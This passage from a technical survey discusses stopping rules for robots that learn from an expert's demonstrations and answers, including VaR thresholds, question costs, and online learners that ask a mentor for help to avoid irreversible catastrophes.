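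When instructions for the cup task were ambiguous, the robot succeeded in 50% of trials with an uncalibrated model, 65% once it could ask for clarification, and 80% after it also learned from interventions. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so each improvement is three more successes. The system also did better than policies trained on the same number of interventions chosen by the two DAgger methods. But those policies had no model to select among their movements afterwards, so the comparison does not show which method chose more useful interventions.

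## When to stop asking

A learner can rank its questions well and still ask too many or too few. Several algorithms leave the number to the designer. Bajgar and colleagues ran their learners for a fixed number of queries, the algorithms of Villin and colleagues take the number of demonstrations as an input, and ThriftyDAgger has a budget for how often the robot may call for help. A budget limits the expert's work but not how much loss remains when it runs out.

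The learner can instead decide when to stop based on what it has learned so far. It can ask until a bound on its policy loss falls below a threshold, as ActiveVaR does, or it can ask as long as it expects an answer to save more than the query cost.

### A risk threshold or a price

Suppose people will use a policy 1,000 times, and asking the expert one question is as undesirable as 5 units of policy loss. If the next answer is expected to lower the mean loss per use from 0.030 to 0.020, it would reduce the total loss by 1,000 × 0.010 = 10 units, so the learner should ask. Later, an answer might lower the mean loss only from 0.006 to 0.004. That would reduce the total loss by 2 units, which is less than 5, so the learner should stop.

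A learner with a strict risk threshold could still need to ask more questions. The mean loss of 0.006 might come from a 3% chance that the policy loses 0.2 on every use, or 200 in total. The 99% VaR is then 0.2 per use, so a learner with a threshold of 0.1 must keep asking. Under the price rule, this risk counts the same as a guaranteed total loss of 6.

Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021), in *Hitting the Target*, write the same trade-off as a total cost for classifiers:

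$$C = (1-a)\,m\,n + j\,l$$

Here $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, $m$ the cost of an error, $n$ the number of predictions over the classifier's lifetime, $j$ the number of labels and $l$ the price of a label. With $m = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, raising the accuracy from 97% to 98% saves 10, as in the example. They use the formula to choose among 13 published stopping criteria, which they compared on nine datasets with three kinds of model. No criterion was best for every combination of costs.

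The number of future uses matters as much as the price. If an answer costs 5 and saves 2 per 1,000 uses, it is worth buying when the policy will be used more than 2,500 times. A manufacturer that will copy a policy to thousands of robots should therefore keep asking long after the owner of a single robot would stop.

The mean loss also gives a quick test of whether to stop, because answers can't save more than the remaining loss. If the mean loss is 0.004 per use and the policy will be used 1,000 times, all further answers together can save at most 4, so even a perfect answer would not be worth 5.

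The two rules differ most when questions stop helping. If every layout the learner can offer has a wall around the mud, no answer lowers the bound on worst-case loss. A learner that stops only when the bound falls below a threshold will then ask forever. A learner that asks only when it expects an answer to lower the bound by some minimum amount will stop at once, but its policy may still be dangerous. It seems sensible to use the minimum improvement to decide whether to ask, and the threshold to decide whether the robot may start work. If the bound is still above the threshold and no question is worth asking, the robot needs another source of evidence or a supervisor.

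### Looking more than one question ahead

To apply the price rule, the learner has to predict how much an answer will save. It can estimate this by multiplying the expected gain in policy value by the number of future uses. This estimate accounts for only the next answer, so it can make the learner stop too early.

Suppose that in the mud grid the expert has gone around the mud twice from the south, the robot will make 1,000 runs from there, and each question carries a penalty of 20.

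| Plan | Expected cost | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| One question in the south | 20 | 0 |
| One question in the west | 20 | 12 |
| One question in the south, and a second if the expert crosses | 21 | 34 |

No single question is worth 20, so a learner following the one-step rule stops asking. The third plan is worthwhile because the learner rarely has to ask the second question, and two crossings in a row would show that the robot had been taking the wrong route.

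Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, apply the price rule to information instead of policy value. Their robot shows a user several paths and asks which is best. It picks the question $Q$ with the highest

$$I(R;\, \text{answer} \mid Q) - c(Q),$$

where $I$ is the information gain about the reward and $c$ is the question's cost. They present a proof that the robot should stop if and only if this figure is negative for every question.

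That holds if the robot must fix its list of questions in advance, because the answers together cannot carry more information than the sum of what each would carry alone. It can fail if the robot can react to a surprising answer. At the same point in the mud grid, a question in the south is worth 0.109 bits, but if the expert crosses, the next one is worth 0.43 bits. Suppose each question must be worth more than 0.115 bits to justify asking it. The robot would stop under the rule, but if it instead asked once, and again only after a crossing, its expected gain would be about 0.009 bits after subtracting 0.115 bits per question. The mistake is tiny here, so the rule is still a reasonable approximation.

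A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tested the rule with simulated users in four environments, and the rule stopped close to the best point in all of them. But the researchers had chosen the value by simulating 100 users and finding where the rule would stop about when learning levelled off, so the test shows that the rule works once someone has found a suitable value.

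Bayesian optimisation, the search for the best setting of a system that is expensive to test, has the same stopping problem. Some stopping rules end the search when the expected improvement from another test falls below its cost. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) extends this idea to tests with different costs, using a classic search model in which each closed box has its own opening cost. Questions to a person also differ in cost, so a similar rule might suit reward learning.

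### Giving the threshold a scale

A threshold in raw policy loss is hard to interpret because the loss depends on the scale of the rewards. Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the loss from a state by the value of the best policy from that state. A normalised VaR of 5% then means that the learned policy very probably earns at least 95% of what the best policy would.

A threshold set as a percentage of the best value fails when that value is close to zero or negative. Suppose that, in a task that never ends, the best policy is worth 2, the learned policy 1 and a random policy −8. The learned policy loses 50% of the best value. With γ = 0.9, subtracting 0.2 from every reward lowers all three values by 2, so the best policy is worth zero and the percentage is undefined. Subtracting 0.3 instead makes the best value −1 and the percentage loss −100%, which is below any positive threshold. Neither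 change affects which policy is best or how much the learned policy loses, which is still 1.

Trinh and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing by the gap between the best policy and a random one. The gap in this example is 10 in all three versions, so the loss is always 10%. Like the normalisation of the reward weights, the choice of divisor changes how the two possible mistakes from the south cell of the mud grid compare:

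| Mistake | Loss | Share of best value | Share of gap to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going round harmless mud | 1.71 | 19% | 37% |
| Crossing costly mud | 3.29 | 45% | 40% |

The two are almost equally bad when measured against a random policy, because a random policy repeatedly enters the mud and so does much worse when the mud penalty is high. In a task where random behaviour is catastrophic, a serious loss can be a small share of the gap. A car that drove at random would crash within seconds, so a driving policy that loses only 5% of the gap could still crash far too often.

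Trinh and colleagues also offer a second measure for robots that already have a usable policy. The robot computes how much better the new policy is than this baseline,

$$\frac{V_R^{\text{robot}} - V_R^{\text{base}}}{V_R^{\text{base}}},$$

and stops when a lower bound on the improvement reaches the user's target. This suits a robot that comes with a safe but mediocre policy. However, dividing by the baseline's value brings back the problem with zero. If the baseline is worth −1 and the new policy 1, the "improvement" is −200%.

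Normalising makes a threshold easier to interpret, but someone still has to choose it. *Regret-Based (ε,δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) recommends setting it to the smallest difference that would matter to a decision. For the robot that sets a table, that could be how far out of place the vase must be before a person would move it back.

### Tests of demonstration sufficiency

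Trinh and colleagues call a set of demonstrations sufficient when, given those demonstrations, the normalised loss is at or below the threshold with at least 95% probability. Their robot receives one demonstration at a time, samples the posterior again, recomputes the VaR bound and stops when the bound is low enough. They compared this with two simpler rules adapted from supervised learning:

- *Convergence*: stop when the policy has stayed the same over a set number of demonstrations in a row.
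- *Validation set*: hold back every third to seventh demonstration, and stop when the policy reproduces all the held-back actions.

The tests used a grid world, a driving task, Lunar Lander and Lavaworld, in which a robot must reach a goal smoothly while avoiding a pit of lava. A simulated expert gave optimal demonstrations from randomly chosen states, and the thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. The researchers rated each rule by its F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when a robot stops asking while its loss is still too high or keeps asking when its loss is already low enough.

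In the grid world and the driving task, the VaR rule had F1 scores close to 1 at every threshold and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation rule. The convergence rule needed slightly fewer than the VaR rule, but its F1 score was much lower. A policy can stay the same just because the last few demonstrations repeated each other. In the two continuous tasks, the VaR rule needed the fewest demonstrations. Overall, its F1 scores were significantly higher than the convergence rule's but not the validation rule's, so its advantage over the validation rule is that it needs fewer demonstrations. The scoring favours the VaR rule somewhat, because neither of the other rules takes the threshold into account.

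Older guarantees require too many demonstrations to be a practical alternative. To reach a threshold of 0.1 with 95% confidence in the grid worlds, Abbeel and Ng's bound requires 1,624,056 demonstrations, and Syed and Schapire's requires 3,654,126. Even at a threshold of 0.5, halfway to a random policy, Abbeel and Ng's bound requires 64,963.

When Trinh and colleagues also let the robot choose its states with ActiveVaR in the grid world and the driving task, it needed 12.95% fewer states than with passive demonstrations and judged its own performance just as accurately. When it used improvement over a baseline as the stopping test, it needed 13.24% fewer. These gains are modest compared with the factor of 3.45 in the barrier grid. It may also matter that the robot asked about the state with the worst loss but stopped based on the average loss, since asking about the worst state does not necessarily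 lower the average fastest.

The stopping test gradually became less reliable as the expert made more mistakes. Its accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. But the share of false positives, where the robot stops although its loss is still too high, passed 5% when about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. False positives are the more dangerous error, so the 20% figure matters more to a designer.

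Eleven people then taught simulated robots in the grid world and the driving task, with a threshold of 0.3. They did not know which stopping rule was in use. After each round, they rated from 1 to 5 how well the policy matched what they wanted.

| | VaR rule | Convergence | Validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world: states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid world: mean rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
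| Driving: states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: mean rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

Stopping earlier reduced the number of demonstrations by a statistically significant amount, with no statistically significant differences in ratings. The ratings came from too few people to show that the policies were equally good, but there is no sign that stopping earlier made them worse.

These people chose their own demonstrations, and the VaR rule needed over 60% fewer from them than from the simulated expert at the same threshold. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people picked informative states, while the simulation picked random ones. If so, a person who can see the whole task may choose better than ActiveVaR, which saved only 13% compared with choosing states at random. This comparison is loose because it draws on separate experiments, and the human advantage would probably not carry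 over to tasks where people cannot see what the robot has misunderstood.

### One bound for each state or one for all

ActiveVaR stops when the VaR is below the threshold in every state. With 64 states and a 95% bound in each, the probability that the loss is below the threshold in all of them at once can be less than 95%. If the losses in different states were independent, it could be as low as 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%.

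In practice the losses are not independent, because a single reward function determines all of them. If the same few reward functions cause the high losses in every state, the joint probability stays near 95%. It can be very low if different reward functions cause them in different states. Suppose a learner considers 100 reward functions equally likely and there are 20 states. In each state the policy has a loss of 10 under four of the reward functions and zero under the rest, and no reward function causes a loss in more than one state. The 95% VaR is then zero in every state, so ActiveVaR stops, even though the policy has a loss of 10 in some state under 80 of the 100 reward functions.

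A designer can get a joint bound by dividing the permitted 5% among the 64 states, as Bajgar and colleagues divide δ by the number of states in their proof for PAC-EIG. The designer then has to use a 99.92% VaR for each state. Bounding that quantile with 95% confidence takes more than 3,800 independent samples, compared with 59 for the 95% VaR.

The learner can instead find the largest loss across all states for each sampled reward function, then take the 95% quantile of these maxima. This bounds the loss in all states jointly, works with the original 59 samples and requires no extra planning. In the example with 20 states, the bound is 10 rather than zero.

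Whether the joint bound is necessary depends on how people will use the robot. If it will run once, from a single starting state, the bound for that state is enough. A household robot will eventually start from almost everywhere, so its owner should want the joint bound. Trinh and colleagues bound the average loss over starting states, which is a single number and so needs no joint bound. But the average can be low even when one state is dangerous, since a loss of 6.4 in one of 64 states adds only 0.1 to it.

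### Checking after every answer

The robot in Trinh and colleagues' work checks its bound after every demonstration and stops the first time the check passes. In classical statistics, repeating a test until it succeeds raises the error rate. A Bayesian learner with the right prior and the right model of the expert doesn't have this problem, because its posterior is correct given the answers it has received, regardless of how it chose the questions or why it stopped.

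This protection is an average over reward functions, though. Suppose the learner in the mud grid starts with a 65% probability that the mud is harmful and asks about the south until the 95% VaR there is zero. If the mud is harmful, the learner stops with the wrong policy about 2% of the time. If the mud is harmless, that rises to about 7%, because two misleading answers in a row are enough to make it stop. The average, weighted by the starting probabilities, is about 4%, which is within the 5% limit, but an owner whose mud is harmless still faces the 7% risk.

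Sampling adds another error. Each check uses a fresh set of reward functions, and with δ = 0.05 there is a 5% chance that the bound is too low. If the true VaR stays just above the threshold for 20 checks, the chance that at least one of them passes by luck can be as high as 64%. Setting δ to 0.0025 for each check keeps the total below 5% and requires only a small change. With 1,000 samples, the learner reports the 969th smallest loss instead of the 961st. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) similarly requires its stopping threshold to keep the sum of the errors over all checks below a fixed limit.

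A designer who does not trust the prior needs a guarantee that holds for every reward function. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) provides one for classifiers, based on a running product:

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1 + \lambda_i\left(\theta - \frac{L_i}{q_i}R_i\right)\right)$$

Here θ is the permitted risk, $R_i$ is the error on case $i$, $q_i$ is the probability of asking for its label, and $L_i$ is 1 if the learner asks and 0 if not. The product $M_t$ works like the money of a gambler who bets that the true risk is below θ, with $\lambda_i$ as the stake. If the true risk is above θ, the bets lose on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 times the starting sum is at most 5%. The learner can therefore check after every answer and stop once $M_t$ reaches 20. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) derives a bound with the same property for a model's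 average loss over its most recent cases.

These methods do not transfer easily to ActiveVaR because they require some randomness in the choice of questions, whereas ActiveVaR always picks the state with the highest score. A learner could set aside some of its questions for random states, but it would lose part of the benefit of choosing. *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (2007) split labels equally between chosen and random examples so that it could decide when to stop, and its advantage over purely random labelling was very narrow. An expert's action also shows only whether the learner disagrees with the expert, not how much reward the disagreement would lose. A guarantee of this kind would therefore limit the rate of disagreement, and the learner would still need a way to relate that rate to policy loss.

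### What a question costs a person

The stopping rule that accounts for the expert's effort requires a measure of that effort. Most experiments just count questions, but studies of the people who answer them show that one question can take much more effort than another.

A question that is efficient for the robot can be hard for the user to answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that is learning how fast to reach for a plate, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. To halve this range, the robot would ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but nobody can tell which they prefer. Information gain avoids such questions, just as it avoids the jail cell. In simulations and with a real robot, users found its questions easier than those chosen by a rule that ignores how unsure the user would be.

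The order of the questions matters too. Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019) argue in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* that a robot that always asks about whatever is most uncertain can slow its teacher down and cause more wrong answers. In their study, 26 people taught a small humanoid robot that asked the question it was most uncertain about, the question that followed most easily from the last one, or a compromise between the two. The compromise balanced the robot's learning and the teacher's workload well. ActiveVaR ignores the previous question, so it may jump between distant parts of a task.

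The timing of questions also involves a trade-off. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had 18 people tidy household objects while wearing smart glasses, through which a robot asked whose the objects were and how people used them. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the need to reconstruct the context at 5.33 on average when the robot asked afterwards and 3.56 when it asked during the task. Questions during the task seemed to interrupt people more (3.20 against 2.28), but the evidence for this difference is weak. Overall workload was about the same either way, and 11 of the 18 preferred questions during the task. A robot could also leave the timing to its teacher. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) tried three modes with 24 people, including one in which the robot asked only when invited.

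The delay before an answer also counts against asking. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several software agents that share one person's attention. They assign separate penalties to the interruption, the time to answer and each period of delay. If the person checks messages in one period out of five, a question takes five periods on average to get an answer, and the penalty for the delay may exceed the penalty for the answer itself. An agent with other work to do in the meantime loses less by waiting, so asking earlier can be the right choice. Each answer also holds up the other agents' questions, so the penalty for asking depends on what they are asking. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that allowed for this reduced the total penalty by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three standard rules. But an agent in this model can never finish its task on a guess,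 so the model does not cover the trade-off between the penalty for asking and residual risk.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) do make that comparison in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, for language models that handle customer requests. They count each question as one unit of effort, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if the model could have done without it. People comparing two conversations with the same number of questions agreed with this measure 75% of the time about which took more effort. Limiting the models to between one and three questions reduced measured effort by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned without a limit. The customers in these tests were simulated.

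The same study lets the value of a unit of attention vary between users and reports the break-even value, above which a user would be better off with fewer questions. A robot could do the same when nobody has measured the burden its questions place on the expert. In the case with 1,000 future uses, it would report that the first question is worth asking if that burden is below 10 and the later one if it is below 2, and the expert could decide whether to answer.

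## Asking during operation when a mistake cannot be undone

Most of the rules so far assume that the learner asks its questions before it starts work and can ask the expert about any state. A robot that learns while it works can do neither. It meets states one at a time, in an order it does not choose, and in each one it must act or ask at once. ThriftyDAgger and RAVIOLI also decide step by step, but they learn over many runs and can start afresh after a failure. A robot cannot start afresh after a mistake that cannot be undone, such as a car hitting a pedestrian.

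This rules out learning by trial and error. An action the learner has never tried might be the best one available or might be fatal, and it cannot find out which by trying. It needs information from outside, and the expert is the obvious source. (The papers on this problem call the expert a mentor.)

### Multiplying small risks

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define a catastrophe as any harm that nobody can repair. At step $t$ the learner sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or lets the expert choose. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product

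$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

A robot's chance of surviving a run is the product of its chances of surviving each step, so small risks compound in a way that an average over steps would hide. A robot that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. To have a 95% chance, it must keep the risk at each step to about 1 in 19,500.

Regret in this model is the expert's product minus the learner's, and it should approach zero as $T$ grows. In ordinary online learning, only the *average* regret per step has to approach zero. A learner that makes 1,000 fatal errors in a million steps has an average regret of 0.001 and would be doing well by that standard.

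The learner never observes the payoffs, because in practice one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the expert's answers.

### Why asking rarely can fail

The learner should also become self-sufficient, with the share of steps on which it asks falling towards zero. Plaut and colleagues prove that in general it cannot do this and also keep its regret low. For any algorithm whose share of queries falls to zero, there are tasks in which its regret approaches 1, the worst possible value, meaning that the learner almost certainly fails to survive where the expert always would.

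The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the learner can't use an answer from one section to infer which action is safe in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 queries. At least 9,000 sections never get a query, so the learner has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the learner takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

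### The rule for asking

To escape this result, Plaut and colleagues add two conditions. The first, *local generalisation*, concerns similar inputs. If $\pi^m$ is the expert's policy, then for any inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

Copying what the expert did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the expert would do now. The constant $L$ limits how fast the danger grows with the distance between the two situations.

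The other condition is that the expert's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. If an adversary may choose every input, the class must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner. If inputs are partly random, so that they cannot concentrate in a tiny region, a finite *VC dimension* is enough. This is the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign actions in every possible combination. For example, the class of policies that brake only above some unknown threshold speed has VC dimension 1, but its Littlestone dimension is infinite because an adversary can keep picking speeds within the range where the threshold could still lie.

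The algorithm approximates the policy class with a finite set of weighted policies and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the expert. At each step, it draws a policy according to the weights, and that policy proposes an action. The algorithm searches its stored answers for the input most similar to the current one where the expert chose that action. If that input is too far from the current one, it asks the expert. It also asks occasionally at random to keep the weights up to date.

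The rule is safe because it matches on the action. Suppose the learner wrongly proposes to overtake. If the expert has never overtaken in similar traffic, the learner asks, however many times it has seen such traffic. If the expert has overtaken in nearly the same conditions, the learner goes ahead, but local generalisation limits the extra danger to $L$ times the small distance between the two cases.

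### How questions become rare without adding risk

The total extra risk is at most the number of mistakes times the risk of each. A learner that will work for longer makes more mistakes, so it compensates by setting a stricter threshold for similarity. With inputs described by $n$ numbers, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the results are

$$\text{regret} \approx T^{-1/(2n+1)}, \qquad \text{queries} \approx T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}.$$

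For one-dimensional inputs between 0 and 1, and $L = 1$, this gives:

| | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Distance beyond which the learner asks | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Mistakes | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total added risk | 1% | 0.1% |
| Queries | 100,000 | 32 million |
| Share of steps with a query | 10% | 3.2% |

The number of queries grows more slowly than the number of steps. About 10,000 inputs spaced 0.0001 apart cover the whole range, and once the learner has answers for them, few new inputs are unfamiliar. In the million-step case, the other 90,000 or so queries are random checks.

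The decrease in risk appears when comparing learners designed to run for different numbers of steps. Within one run, risk still adds up with each step, so the guarantee no longer holds if a designer sets the threshold for a million steps and then runs the robot for a billion.

More dimensions make the rates far worse, because covering the space takes many more answers. With ten dimensions, the share of steps with a query falls to 10% only after about 10⁴² steps.

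### Actions that change what comes next

In this model, regret compares the learner and the expert on the same inputs, so it misses the harm of steering into a bad situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Once the learner is in Hell, all its actions are equally good, so it would get a perfect score on a measure that evaluates it only in the states it reaches. Policy loss measured from the current state misses the same harm.

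They therefore compare two separate runs from the same start, one by the expert and one by the learner. The setting is a Markov decision process with infinitely many states, no resets and possibly no way back from some of them. Their proof has three steps:

1. Take any algorithm that learns the expert's policy when it sees every answer. Let it see answers only at random steps, about $k$ out of $T$. Its regret grows by a factor of about $T/k$ compared with $k$ steps of full answers.
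2. Add the rule of asking about unfamiliar states. Each remaining mistake now adds little risk, so the algorithm avoids catastrophe almost as well as the expert.
3. Show that this algorithm, unchanged, also earns nearly as much reward as the expert.

The last step works because the learner never sees payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them. The bound on risk then holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, and the proof can use payoffs that represent the probability of moving into a given set of states. The learner is therefore only slightly more likely than the expert to end up in any bad set of states, and the gap in total reward is at most $T + 1$ times the bound on risk.

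Both the regret and the number of queries then grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, again leaving out constants and logarithms. For one dimension and a million steps, that is about 32,000 queries and an average shortfall in reward of 3.2% per step. Two earlier methods, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy, also had guarantees for tasks with traps, but they assumed a finite number of states, and their regret bounds grow linearly with that number.

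### Asking when models of the expert disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) does not use a measure of similarity. Its learner has a possibly infinite list of models of the expert and a posterior over them. At each step it considers the most probable models. A model is included if its posterior weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.

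For each action, the learner then finds the *lowest* probability that any of these models gives it, and takes the action with that probability. The lowest probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the learner asks the expert with the probability that is left over:

$$\theta = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi} \pi(a \mid \text{history}).$$

In the south cell of the mud grid, suppose the learner considers two models plausible. If the mud is harmless, the expert crosses with probability 0.73 and goes left or right with probability 0.13 each. If the mud is costly, these probabilities are 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49. The learner takes each action with the smaller of its two probabilities (0.02, 0.13 and 0.13) and asks the remaining 72% of the time. When only the costly model remains, the learner stops asking and goes left or right at random, as the expert does, whereas SAGE would keep asking about this tie.

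Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on the expected sum of θ³ over all time:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $w$ is the prior weight of the true model. Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking must fall towards zero, although the learner may never stop asking altogether. The true model also stays in the serious set for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

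As long as it does, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as under the expert. If the learner has a 1% chance of asking at each of 100 steps, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance under the expert has at most a 2.7-in-a-million chance under the learner, since 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7. The learner never causes anything the expert would never cause. These guarantees hold for harm of any size and don't require the environment to restart.

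The general bounds are far too loose to estimate how many questions the learner will ask in practice. Cohen and colleagues tested the learner in a simulated travel agency, where it chose restaurants for three fussy clients and had 531,441 models of the expert. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps that called for a recommendation, and no client ever quit. The theorem's limit for the same case is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ questions.

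The bound on unlikely events, which has to allow for θ varying with the history, is weaker still. With two equally likely models, two actions, α = 0.05 and 100 steps, the bound is below 1 only for events with a probability of less than about 10⁻⁹²⁰ under the expert. These theorems show that safe imitation without resets is possible in principle. The evidence that it might need few questions comes from the small travel agency simulation, in which the true expert was on the learner's list.

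### Compared with a quantile

If every possible loss depends on one unknown, such as the penalty for mud, the 5% risk that a 95% Value-at-Risk excludes is 5% over the robot's whole life. But a working robot keeps meeting new unknowns, and if it accepts an independent 5% risk 20 times, its chance of avoiding every loss is 36%.

A designer could use a stricter quantile for longer jobs. Holding the total risk to about 5% over 1,000 independent choices requires a 99.995% VaR for each choice. Bounding that quantile from above with 95% confidence takes about 59,900 independent samples, compared with 59 for a 95% VaR. The posterior would also have to be accurate that far into its tail, where fast approximations are least reliable.

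The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues limit the total from the start and need no prior. But a designer cannot use them to tell whether a particular robot is safe today, because the bounds contain unspecified constants and an $L$ that may be unknown. VaR at least produces a number that the designer can compare with a threshold before letting the robot act.

### Can the learner recognise the unfamiliar?

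These proofs rely heavily on local generalisation. Without it, the learner might have to match the expert perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues show is impossible even for simple classes of policy. Whether the condition holds depends on how the learner represents its inputs. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks. But if the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, a representation based on size alone violates the condition, and a better one would need to place the two spots far apart.

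The learner doesn't need to know $L$ or build the representation itself, but it does need to measure the distance to its nearest stored case without error. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which does not exist. The algorithm also takes too much computation for practical use. The 2025 paper suggests starting with a set of existing expert data, which would remove the need to cover the whole space with queries. A rule like ActiveVaR would be well suited to choosing that data before deployment.

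Cohen and colleagues' method does not use distances, but it requires the true expert to be on its list of models. They concede that this will often be unrealistic when the expert is a real person. They also give no general advice for setting α, which should be well below the true model's prior weight, and the designer can only estimate that weight.

### Can the expert be trusted?

All these guarantees are relative to the expert. If the expert is 99.9% safe at each step, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, and so does a learner with zero regret. Plaut and colleagues accept this and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no almost perfectly safe expert exists for it.

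*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) allows several experts and lets the learner pursue reward instead of copying them. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the learner therefore has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. Whenever the value it predicts falls to −1 or below, an expert takes over. Experts also take over at random for short stretches, so the learner can find out whether they know a better strategy. The number of steps on which the learner does noticeably worse than the best expert grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$.

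The random stretches take up more time than you might expect from that rate. With a discount factor of 0.9, experts would be in control about 20% of the time around the millionth step and about 3% of the time around the billionth.

The safety result is that the learner will never be the first to cause an event if L is at least $2^{K+C}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and $C$ is a constant. For a 50-bit program, L has to be over 10¹⁵. The bound on the number of safety handovers grows in proportion to L, so strong protection may require very frequent interruptions. The learner is also uncomputable, and it avoids good surprises as well as bad ones.

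The protection ends if an expert causes the event first. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that even a normally careful expert could do so, because each expert takes over a situation that others have created. For example, a surgeon may have to finish an operation that they would never have started this way.

### What if nobody answers?

Keeping an expert always available to take over is difficult, and a car about to crash cannot wait for a delayed answer. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, add that a human supervisor for every system may become impractical as the number of systems grows. Their learner has no expert and can only *commit*, by following a policy it already has, or *abstain*. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

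The existing policy works well for a typical input, and its reward changes gradually with distance from that input. The learner always abstains beyond a distance of $\ln T$, about 13.8 for a million steps. Within that distance, it divides the inputs into small cells and commits in each until the results show that doing so is harmful. It therefore learns only from mistakes that its assumptions limit to a tolerable size.

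Some caution of this kind is unavoidable. Liaw and Plaut prove that a learner that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret if extreme inputs are common enough. They also prove that if every input is very far from the typical one, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret falls to zero. Their method achieves this for any fixed distribution of inputs, but slowly. In one dimension, the main term of the bound, leaving out constants, is 1.9 million after a million steps, whereas a learner that always abstained would lose at most 1 million.

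The model also applies only when abstaining is safe. A system that reads medical scans can decline to give an opinion and leave the patient no worse off. But a car in the fast lane can't safely stop, and a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may do as much harm as one that makes the wrong cut.
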